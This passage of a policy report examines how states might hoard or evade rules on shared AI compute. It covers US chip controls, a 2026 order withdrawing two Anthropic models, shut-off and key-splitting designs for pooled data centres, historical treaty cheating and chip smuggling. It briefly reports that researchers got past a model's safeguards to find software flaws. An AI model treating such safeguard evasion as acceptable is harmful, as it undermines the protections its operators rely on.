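If the answer to the first question is no, there was no defection. If it is yes, the party will probably say that a security exception permits the restriction, since states are unlikely to sign an AI agreement without one. The other three questions help show whether that claim is genuine.

### Who holds the world's compute

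AI computing power is far more concentrated than rice or vaccine production. Researchers measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many operations per second. One Google chip, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google owned about 25% of the world's total at the end of 2025, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculated that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

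Ownership figures don't show who uses the compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they run on, and the Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Customs records, which track location instead, suggest that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026). Whether compute is measured by ownership or location, the US government could restrict most of the world's supply with orders to a handful of companies. Hoarding by one country could therefore do serious damage without spreading from country to country the way rice hoarding did.

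Delay also does more harm with chips than with grain. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that demand still exceeds supply and that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the chips installed today will provide only about 40% of the world's computing power a year from now. A country that received no new chips in that year would lose about 60% of its share, so even a nominally temporary restriction can leave a partner far behind.

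### American chip controls

When the United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, it said the chips could support weapons programmes, military modernisation and human rights abuses. The controls were not defection, because the United States had never promised China these chips.

Restrictions on friendlier countries are more relevant to a sharing agreement. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped exports of AI compute to most of the world. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted by Just Security. The Commerce Department also said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries. The decision to rescind it was good news for those countries, but it showed them that an American election could change their supply.

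The controls on China have since become looser in one respect and tighter in another. A January 2026 rule allows case-by-case sales of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. In *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips and asked whether those sales would leave fewer for American buyers. The US Senate had shown the same concern in 2025, when it passed a measure giving American customers priority over buyers in China and other restricted countries, but the measure was dropped from the final bill. Putting domestic buyers first is a different aim from keeping chips out of weapons programmes, and a partner should watch for signs that the first is replacing the second.

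The rule of 16 November 2026 on rented computing raises this question for third countries. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, it requires a licence to supply any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. ChinaTalk estimates that China gets about a fifth of its AI compute this way. The rule also requires licences for all advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, to stop buyers there from passing them on to China.

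Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt from this last requirement if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. A Malaysian company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American company could install next door without one. The exemption may be reasonable if American companies are less likely to divert chips, but it gives them an advantage over local rivals. The government will decide applications case by case and has not said which factors it will consider, so a company that is refused a licence may never learn whether security was the reason.

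### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, Americans included. Reports that the US had blocked foreigners are therefore right about the order but not about its effect. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

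| Date (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released for general use | Released to a small group of partners for cyber defence |
| 12 June | Withdrawn from all users | Withdrawn from all users |
| 26 June | Still withdrawn | Approved for selected US organisations |
| 1 July | Restored worldwide | Restored |

A Commerce Department letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* shows that the 26 June approval also covered foreign employees of the selected organisations and of Anthropic.

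The government cited national security but gave no details in its order. Anthropic later traced the decision to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if the result is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could get from a Chinese company.

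The order was not defection, because no known American promise guaranteed other countries access to these models. The administration had a programme to promote AI exports, but the benefits that Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) lists, such as faster licence reviews and access to federal credit, help the companies selling AI without guaranteeing anything to their customers.

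The order does poorly on the other questions. It cut off close allies, and Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that many of them were already using Mythos for cybersecurity. The controls lasted only 18 days, but nobody outside the government could have known that on 12 June. There is little sign of consultation either. Semafor's *White House's Anthropic block set to dominate G7* describes the move as sudden and the allies as alarmed, and days later the European Commission was still working out the order's practical effects.

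Even so, the order was a poor way to hoard, because Americans lost access too. The way Mythos 5 returned looks more like national preference, because US organisations got it back first. DW reports that the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. That suggests safety was a real concern, but it doesn't explain why US organisations regained access first.

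Allies learned that it could happen again. Lawfare notes that the United States had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, some European researchers called for Europe to build its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could compete and preferred contracts guaranteeing access, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. If the US government itself guaranteed access, which it had not done in June, breaking that promise would count as defection.

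### China's draft controls on AI technology

China can retaliate by restricting its capable models and engineering methods, though not by withholding leading AI chips. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

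The draft would control the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would also exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. These rules only partly fit the stated aim, because someone who wants to misuse a model can often do so through an app, although the developer can at least watch for misuse and close the account. The draft would also leave foreign users dependent on a service that Beijing could later order the company to stop.

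As with the American controls, adopting the list would not be defection, because China has made no binding promise to share these technologies. It could become defection if China's proposed cooperation organisation acquired a charter obliging members to share models. Publishing a draft also gives partners more warning than Anthropic's customers had. But exporters must now register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

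### Early signs

In these cases, several things happened before supply stopped or while partners could still respond. None proves that a government means to hoard, since each can have an innocent explanation.

- Buyers order far more than their usual needs. Rich countries had reserved most of the promised vaccine doses before any regulator in Europe or North America had approved one.
- A government starts requiring exporters to register or seek authorisation. It may only want information, but it then has a list of shipments that it can stop, as Italy showed within weeks of the EU's new rule.
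- Politicians argue that domestic buyers should come first, when they had previously justified controls by what an adversary might do with the goods.
- Officials can refuse licences without published criteria, or exempt buyers by nationality and not by risk.
- After an emergency restriction, a government restores supply to its own organisations before equally trusted foreign ones.
- Another large supplier imposes a restriction. In the food crisis, large exporters were the most likely to follow.
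- A party that contributes data, samples or sites complains that it gets little in return. Partners may dismiss this as haggling, but Indonesia's complaint came with a halt to its samples.

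## Designing shared AI resources so that hoarding does not pay

Indonesia could bargain over flu vaccines because it still had virus samples to withhold. A state that has already shipped its chips to a partner's data centre has much less to bargain with if the partner decides to keep them. The members of a shared AI project therefore need to settle its terms before anyone contributes, while each can still withhold its contribution.

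### What to pool

Members can sometimes promise to share a resource without moving it into a common pool. The International Energy Agency (IEA), founded in 1974 after the 1973 oil crisis, works this way. According to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*, each member must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports and be ready to join the others in releasing them during a severe disruption. Members can keep the oil at home, where no partner can seize it, but a member could still refuse to release its stocks.

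Governments could each keep a reserve of computing power and promise to open it to the others in an emergency. Idle chips make a poor reserve because newer ones soon outperform them. It would be cheaper to use the chips for low-priority work that their owner could interrupt.

Plans for developing AI jointly would pool much more. Most of them concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single, highly secure facility with the sole right to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban large training runs everywhere else and share the facility's results. This would end the race among the members, but it would also create a strong incentive to seize the facility, since whoever controlled it would control the world's only advanced AI.

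The research group Forethought calls its plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. Forethought's overview, *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), describes most of this work as closer to a draft than the group's usual publications.

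*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) sets out a model that pools mainly money. Private companies develop AGI and keep the chips and the weights, while people and governments around the world can buy shares in them. Foreign investors would rely mostly on property law, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks may prove sturdier than a scheme designed specifically for AGI.

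In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) divides shareable AI resources into data, compute, models, knowledge and energy. He argues that copying a dataset doesn't use it up, but that the labour and equipment that maintain it can still run short. For a group worried about hoarding, it matters more whether members can take back what they share. Nobody can reliably recall model weights, so it would be prudent to pool compute first and share the weights only after the arrangement has survived a few disputes.

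### Where to put the chips

Suppose five states each contribute 20,000 chips to a pool of 100,000, and each may use a fifth of the total. State A hosts 50,000 of the chips. If it seizes them and the others cut it off from the rest, it ends up with 50,000 chips instead of 20,000.

Now suppose the others have a remote shut-off, a technical means of disabling hardware that they do not physically hold, and that it disables the seized chips with probability p. Seizure stops paying when

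50,000(1 − p) ≤ 20,000,

which gives p ≥ 0.6. More generally, a host that hosts a fraction h of the chips and may use a fraction s of them has nothing to gain once p ≥ 1 − s/h. If A hosts only as many chips as it contributed, s equals h and the gain disappears even without a shut-off.

This assumes that A values a seized chip no more than a shared one. If sole control made each chip worth twice as much, the required probability would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. Even if A hosted only its own 20,000 chips, the shut-off would have to work half the time. A cap on hosting is therefore a good safeguard against a state that wants more compute, but it is less effective if the state wants to be the only one with an advanced model.

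The members can also deliver the chips in instalments. If the pool grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI computing power have, A's one-fifth share after a year would be worth 50,000 of today's chips, as many as it could have seized at the start. From then on, a host that had cheated and could get no new chips would be worse off than if it had cooperated. Withholding new chips would do little to deter a host that can buy or make them elsewhere.

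Forethought would put half of its project's compute in the United States and half in the other founding countries, partly to make the project attractive to Washington and partly because electricity is generally cheaper and easier to expand in the US. The US would also hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. If each country could use compute in proportion to its equity, the US would gain none by seizing the half it hosts, because it could already use 52%. The other founders would each host 6.25% of the compute on average but own less than 2% of the equity, so they could gain compute by seizing their chips. Considering chips alone, deterring them would require a shut-off that worked at least 70% of the time.

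Forethought worries that the US might take full control of the data centres after the project has created AGI, a risk that counting chips doesn't capture. If New Zealand seized a data centre, it would gain chips but face eight angry partners, including the United States. The US would gain sole control of the most powerful technology in the world, and its partners would have far fewer ways to punish it.

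Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a neutral host because it is stable and on good terms with both the US and China. If the whole pool sat on the territory of a host entitled to 1% of it, the formula would require a shut-off that worked 99% of the time to deter the host from seizing it. But a small state would also have to fear retaliation from the great powers, so the likelier danger is that one of those powers would take over the facility by force or pressure. Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would leave less to seize at each site but be harder to secure.

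Bostrom would spread data centres across several countries for a different reason. If the US government confiscated the company, other governments could, as a last resort, seize the assets in their own territory. Each host would then hold something the others wanted back. That could discourage the first seizure, or one seizure could set off others, as happened with rice export bans in 2007–08.

The IEA's rules on emergency oil are a more modest precedent. A member may store oil in another country and count it towards its 90-day requirement, but only if the two governments have agreed to guarantee access in a crisis. The Serum Institute's foreign customers had no such guarantee from India's government. Any state that puts its chips in another country should insist on a guarantee of access, even though the host could still break it.

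### Who can switch them off

Forethought's plan would give the leaders of every founding country access to a remote shut-off for the project's data centres. The project would also encrypt its model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought says both measures are meant to guard against defection by the United States.

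Cryptographers can split a key among nine holders so that any six can reconstruct it but five learn nothing. The US would therefore need five partners to unlock the model, and any four founders could prevent it. Six other founders could also unlock the model over American objections, which Washington might find hard to accept.

It matters a great deal how many countries must act together to trigger the shut-off. Bostrom describes a scheme in which several countries each use a cryptographic key to send regular signed messages to the data centres. The machines run only while they receive a minimum number of these messages. With nine key-holders and a minimum of four messages, any six countries could stop the machines by staying silent, but five could not. A host can block an order to stop by cutting a cable, but under Bostrom's scheme that would stop the machines.

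The four states other than A in the earlier example can show how the minimum affects the result. Suppose each has an 80% chance of withholding its message after a real seizure, and a 5% chance of withholding it wrongly in an ordinary period, through a technical fault or to extort a concession. If the states decide independently, the results are as follows.

| States that must withhold | Chance of a halt after a seizure | Chance of a wrongful halt |
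|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.8% | 18.5% |
| Any two | 97% | 1.4% |
| Any three | 82% | 0.05% |
| All four | 41% | Below 0.001% |

If any one state can stop the machines, the pool will often stand idle for no good reason. If all four must agree to stop them, the host is more likely than not to get away with a seizure. Requiring two looks like the best choice with these numbers, but states rarely decide independently. A host strong enough to frighten one partner can probably frighten the others too, which would lower all the figures in the middle column.

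### How to divide the benefits

Members have less reason to cheat if they stand to lose something valuable, and more reason to contribute if they know in advance what they will get in return. Indonesia wanted that assurance in 2007. Under the influenza framework that WHO members agreed in 2011, the WHO signs contracts before a pandemic with vaccine makers and others who receive virus samples. The contracts oblige these recipients to provide something in exchange, such as a share of their vaccine output.

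WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports more than 100 signed contracts, which secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, and $350 million in contributions. That is an achievement, but there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011, so nobody has had to deliver the vaccines. A government could also still halt exports, which was the weakness of the Serum Institute's contract with COVAX.

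The WHO Pandemic Agreement would extend the idea to other diseases. It includes a target of sharing 20% of production in real time, according to The Independent Panel (2025), a review body created during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments adopted the agreement in May 2025, but KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reported that they got the votes only by postponing the most contentious details. Those details, which cover how countries will share pathogens and what they will receive in return, belong in an annex that is still unfinished. In November 2026, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target date for finishing it. Countries can't begin to consider ratifying the agreement until they have adopted the annex, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption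 of pathogen access system*.

Much of the dispute is over when the duty to share benefits should begin. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that more than 80 states proposed standard contracts in December 2025 that would bind users of pathogens from the moment they got access. Many belong to an African group or to a group of mostly developing countries that includes Indonesia. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that contracts covering even early research would slow it down, burden small companies and encourage people to avoid the system. Poorer countries want guarantees before they share because they remember COVID-19. Richer countries point out that scientists developed vaccines so fast partly because Chinese researchers had put the virus's genome in a public database in January 2020.

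The African group has proposed a system that would leave samples and raw data under the control of the countries that provide them, while the EU has proposed one that would link existing laboratories and databases under common rules. Both systems would attach a permanent identifier to each sample and to any genetic sequence made from it, so that a country could trace how others had used its contribution. A shared AI project could do something similar for training data, since a contributor can hardly claim its share of the benefits if it can't show which models were trained on its data.

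Forethought's proposal would reserve 10% of the AI project's equity for all countries in good standing, meaning those that don't train frontier models without permission or attack members. Half of this would be divided equally among the countries and half according to population. If about 190 countries took part, each would get less than 0.03% of the project's equity from the equal half. These countries would also get cheap, restricted access to the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Forethought hopes that these benefits will discourage them from stealing the model weights or starting a race of their own. That might work for small countries. China would get a larger share because of its population, but probably not enough to make it abandon its own models.

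A country that lost its good standing would lose all these benefits and be shut out of AI-related trade. Exclusion is a blunt penalty because it treats a country that slightly exceeds a training limit the same as one that steals the weights. Members might hesitate to use it for small breaches, which would then go unpunished. Garrido-Merchán draws on Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and water. She found that lasting arrangements tend to have penalties proportionate to the offence. An AI pool could reduce a member's computing time or delay its access to new models before expelling it.

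Hausenloy and colleagues expect their facility's first outputs to be scientific discoveries, which cost almost nothing to share. Once members have these, nobody can take them back. But Hausenloy and colleagues accept that security may require restricting the most advanced research to only some of the countries in the ban. Most members would then give up their own AI development in return for research they couldn't see.

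Investors in Bostrom's model would receive profits in proportion to their shares. He estimates that this would be slightly more equal than a project owned by the US government, even if every American had the same stake in it. On a scale where 1 means that one person owns everything, he puts worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92 and the American project at 0.96. Both are far from equal, and a state with little money to invest would get little from either. The better argument that his model would discourage hoarding is that influential Americans would own shares too, and would lose money if their government's conduct destroyed confidence in the company.

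### What to do in a shortage

A shortage makes seizure more tempting. In the five-state example, suppose a fire destroys 30,000 of the chips outside A's territory. Each state's share falls to 14,000, while A still hosts 50,000. A's gain from seizing them rises from 30,000 to 36,000, and the shut-off must now work with a probability of 0.72 instead of 0.6. Members who choose their safeguards when chips are plentiful should leave some margin for a shortage.

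The IEA's founding agreement has a strict rule for sharing oil in a severe shortage. Each country is entitled to its permitted consumption minus the amount it must draw from its own reserves. For example, if a country may consume 93 units a day and must draw 5 from its reserves, it is entitled to 88. If its production and imports total 95, it must pass on 7 to countries that have less than their entitlement. The IEA's six collective actions have all been looser. Members released extra oil to the market, and each was supposed to contribute in proportion to its share of the group's oil consumption.

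The largest of these began on 11 March 2026, after war in the Middle East disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. All 32 members agreed to make 400 million barrels available, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). An IEA table (2026) shows pledges of 426 million, including 172 million from the US and 80 million from Japan. Canada and Mexico, which have no duty to hold stocks because they are net oil exporters, promised to produce about 28 million barrels more.

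Delivery was slow. Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026) reported that in early October about 100 million of the pledged barrels had yet to reach the market. By mid-November, members had released 349 million barrels, and their schedules would bring the total to about 420 million by the end of February 2027, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). Some members gave more than they had promised.

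This is encouraging evidence that states will share during what the IEA calls the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. But they sold the oil, and lower world prices helped their own voters. A state that gave up computing power during a race to build AGI might help a rival overtake it, and no market price would make up for that.

The release also did not stop governments from restricting exports. In April, the IEA's head, Fatih Birol, said several countries were holding on to stocks and limiting exports, according to Reuters' *IMF, World Bank, IEA urge countries to stop hoarding energy supplies* (2026). He didn't name them, so they may not have been IEA members. Before the G7 group of rich democracies met in October, Trump warned he might ban exports of American diesel unless the other members put more on the market. The group then agreed to release 100 million barrels,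 though JPMorgan analysts thought most of this oil had already been pledged in March. Its members also said they intended not to restrict energy exports to one another, according to UA.News' *IEA accelerated oil reserve release due to tight diesel market* (2026).

Trump's threat would have been less useful if the March agreement had set firm delivery dates. The US had some reason to be impatient, because its emergency reserve had fallen to its lowest level since 1982. Even in October, the IEA's board asked members to finish their releases promptly but "in line with national circumstances", a phrase that could excuse almost any delay. An agreement on sharing compute should set delivery dates as well as amounts, and it should forbid members from restricting exports to one another during a shortage.

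### Whether a shut-off would work

The risk to a host is the chance that the others use the shut-off multiplied by the chance that it works. If the hardware works 75% of the time, the others must be at least 80% likely to use it for the combined chance to reach the required 60%.

The other four states may well hesitate to disable A's chips, because they would still have only the 50,000 left to them after A's seizure. A could offer them the use of 15,000 in return for leaving its machines running. They would then have 65,000 and A would keep 35,000, still 15,000 more than it had before it cheated. Bostrom's scheme doesn't prevent such a bargain, because the others can agree to keep sending their messages. They have good reason to refuse if they expect to share resources with A, or with other hosts watching A, for many years. But they might also fear that a nuclear power would treat disabling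 its data centres as an attack.

The host might also defeat the shut-off, since it has the machines and can prepare in secret, perhaps by replacing the parts that check for messages. Bostrom mentions the scheme only as one possible measure, and Forethought would split the weights only "if technically feasible". Both ideas need something like the tamper-resistant chips that Aarne and Petrie assume, and the chips would have to resist a government with plenty of time and its best engineers.

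Splitting the weights protects a model only in storage, because a data centre has to decrypt them to run it. A host that seized the building while the model was running might be able to copy the weights, unless the chips kept them hidden even from the operator. For the United States, a copy would be worth more than the project's chips. American companies already own most of the world's AI compute, so the US could run the stolen model on their machines after its partners had shut down the project's chips.

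It is also doubtful that the United States would accept these terms. Forethought argues that the country would gain partners' money, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips, and would still control most of what the project did. If these benefits did not persuade it, countries such as the Netherlands could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. Forethought admits many of these threats look unlikely now, but expects governments to behave very differently once they believe AGI is close.

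Forethought thinks an international project is more likely if American leaders expect AI to start improving itself very rapidly. But that belief could just as easily make hoarding more likely, because leaders who held it would also see the greatest value in having AGI to themselves. Trump's announced ban on American companies building data centres abroad also conflicts with Forethought's and Bostrom's wish to spread them across countries.

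Washington might find it easier to accept a shut-off that covered only the chips its partners contributed, but in the example this would remove the deterrent. If A's own 20,000 chips were safe, it could expect to have 20,000 + 30,000(1 − p) after a seizure, which is never less than the 20,000 it gets by complying. The shut-off deters A only because it puts A's own chips at risk, and a powerful host is likely to resist that condition more than any other.

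## Recognising compliance evasion

A party that evades a rule hopes nobody will notice, so that it can gain from cheating and keep the benefits of the agreement, whereas a government that seizes its partners' chips can't hide it for long. In the repeated game, slow detection made cheating worthwhile even for fairly patient states, and real evaders have often had many years before anyone could prove what they were doing. The clearest cases come from older treaties.

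### A secret programme: Soviet biological weapons

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or transferring biological weapons but provides for no inspectors. The country had been working on such weapons since the 1920s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how Soviet leaders decided at about the time of the signing to expand the work, using genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful in war. A secret order of 1971 created Biopreparat, the programme's civilian arm. The whole programme grew to more than forty sites and about 40,000 people.

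The government guarded this programme even more closely than its nuclear weapons, which were legal. Many of the scientists thought they were only matching American cheating. President Nixon had ended the US programme in 1969 and let journalists watch the destruction of its stocks, but the KGB told Soviet scientists that the Americans had continued in secret. When Soviet officials toured former US weapons facilities in August 1972, the health minister complained that the visit was superficial. The United States had kept its word but had failed to convince the Soviet Union, or at least to take away its excuse for cheating.

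Western governments learned the scale of the programme from a defector. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, fled in 1989 and described an effort ten times larger than American and British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In 1992, a second senior defector, Ken Alibek, added details, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation and ordered an end to the programme. Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have since returned to denying it. The Soviet Union had cheated for 17 years before outsiders knew how much, and Russia admitted it only after the regime had changed.

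### False reports: Soviet whaling

The Soviet Union also signed the 1946 whaling convention, which came to limit catches, protect some species and require accurate reports of each whale's species, sex and length. In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham reconstructed the true catches from declassified industry reports and interviews with former whalers. Soviet fleets killed an estimated 534,119 whales and left 178,726 of them, about a third, out of their reports to the International Whaling Commission. Some of the reported Antarctic catches for 1946–86 differ greatly from the reconstructed ones.

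| Species | Reported catch | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Blue and pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species | 185,768 | 338,336 |

The fleets reported more fin whales than they caught, perhaps to account for the meat and oil from whales they could not admit to killing. In the North Pacific they killed undersized female sperm whales and reported many of them as males. From these reports, the commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males, and it lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to hunt the smaller females. Females were in fact the more depleted sex, so the change made the problem worse.

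The whalers had strong reasons to cheat. Moscow set production targets with little regard for how many whales were left, paid bonuses of 25% to 60% of salary to crews that met them, and often used one year's catch as the next year's target. In 1966, 73% of one fleet's catch broke the rules, and the fleet still missed its target. In the 1968 season, its inspectors received two telegrams at once, one containing an objection to the illegal catches and the other a suggestion to produce another 12,000 tons. Some officials evidently wanted to obey the convention, but meeting the target took priority.

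The Soviet Union's large-scale illegal whaling began in 1948 and stopped in 1972, when the International Whaling Commission introduced international observers. The Soviet Union had opposed this for years. Some fleets kept falsifying data for a few more years. Other members had known that the Soviet Union was cheating, though probably not how much. Russia revealed the campaign in 1993. According to NOAA Fisheries, the US fisheries agency, scientists could then correct the catch record because the industry had kept accurate figures in secret reports.

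### A disputed reading: the missile that ended the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It did not cover missiles for ships and aircraft, which both sides could test from a fixed launcher on land. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* accuses Russia of using this exception as cover for a banned missile, the 9M729. Russia first flew it well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could have been legal for some missile, but by combining them Russia developed a mobile, land-based missile of prohibited range.

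The United States dates the missile's development to the mid-2000s and began raising the issue with Russia in 2013. Russia denied the allegations and did not acknowledge the missile's existence until Washington published its Russian designation. It then said that the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. Washington did not publish its tracking data, so outsiders had to weigh one government's word against the other's. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

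Better public evidence emerged only in 2025, six years after the treaty ended. The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025), which relays a Reuters report, gives Ukraine's count of 23 launches since late August 2025. One missile reportedly flew more than 1,200 kilometres, two and a half times the 480 kilometres Russia had declared, and analysts reviewed photographs of debris marked 9M729. Russia might have extended the missile's range after the treaty ended, so this flight doesn't prove that earlier versions could fly as far, but it makes the declared range hard to believe.

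Russia has also made accusations. When it dropped a voluntary moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles in August 2025, it complained that an American missile had flown more than 499 kilometres in a test, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. The test took place in October 2021, after the treaty had ended, so it was not a violation.

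### Production out of sight: CFC-11

The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to end production of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. Emissions should then have fallen steadily as the remaining gas leaked from old foam and equipment. Instead they rose between 2012 and 2017, and NOAA, the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, thinks unreported new production may have been the cause (NOAA, 2021).

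In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used air samples to trace much of the rise to two provinces, Shandong and Hebei. Caixin Global (2019) reported that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tons a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, which accounted for 40% to 60% of the global increase. A campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, also bought foam from three Chinese companies and found CFC-11 in every sample. China disputed the evidence.

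Air samples can identify a province but not a factory, and they left roughly half of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions unexplained. They also can't show who knew about the production. If the producers hid it from their government, they evaded the rule and Beijing was guilty at most of poor supervision. Exposure seems to have helped, since global emissions fell from 2018 to 2019 by about as much as they had risen. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) suggests that prompt reporting and action by Chinese industry and government may have prevented a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. But foam and equipment in the region may hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013, most of which will eventually escape.

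### Smuggled AI chips

The evidence of evasion in AI comes from national rules and voluntary pledges. Most of it concerns US export controls. China never accepted these controls, so it breaks no promise by using restricted chips that were smuggled in violation of American law. The cases are still useful because they show how little of this evasion outsiders can see.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of it, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

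Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were smuggled, reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled it up for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each one probably sells, which gave about 700,000. The two results are reassuringly close, but both depend heavily on guesswork. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its sales model builds on a 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. An earlier ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 started from the same study, so it is only weak confirmation.

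Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list of diverted chips, and no court has ruled on either. The larger involves Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged one of its senior executives and two other men with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, as reported in AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), a Southeast Asian company ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers, and at least $510 million worth of them went to China. The FBI accuses the men of fabricating documents and deceiving auditors. The executive has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged the company, which says the alleged conduct broke its rules.

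The other case is Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips were not necessarily smuggled, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. The US government has been investigating since 2024 and now has a criminal inquiry under way, but it has announced no charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Megaspeed said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of illegal exports. It has since hired a US law firm to count its chips, according to The Korea Times' *Megaspeed, firm central to Jensen Huang's scandal, pledges to cooperate* (2026).

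In October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of another Californian company in a case involving $300 million worth of servers, and again alleged false paperwork, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. By November the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations.

Customs records can reveal signs of evasion even when no one is caught. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries often classify the same shipment differently, so the $3.2 billion gap doesn't prove smuggling, but it is roughly what the criminal cases would suggest. Individual diverted shipments are much harder to find. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, searched trade data for 2023–25 and identified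 50, worth $13.4 million in total.

### Chips designed to fit the rule

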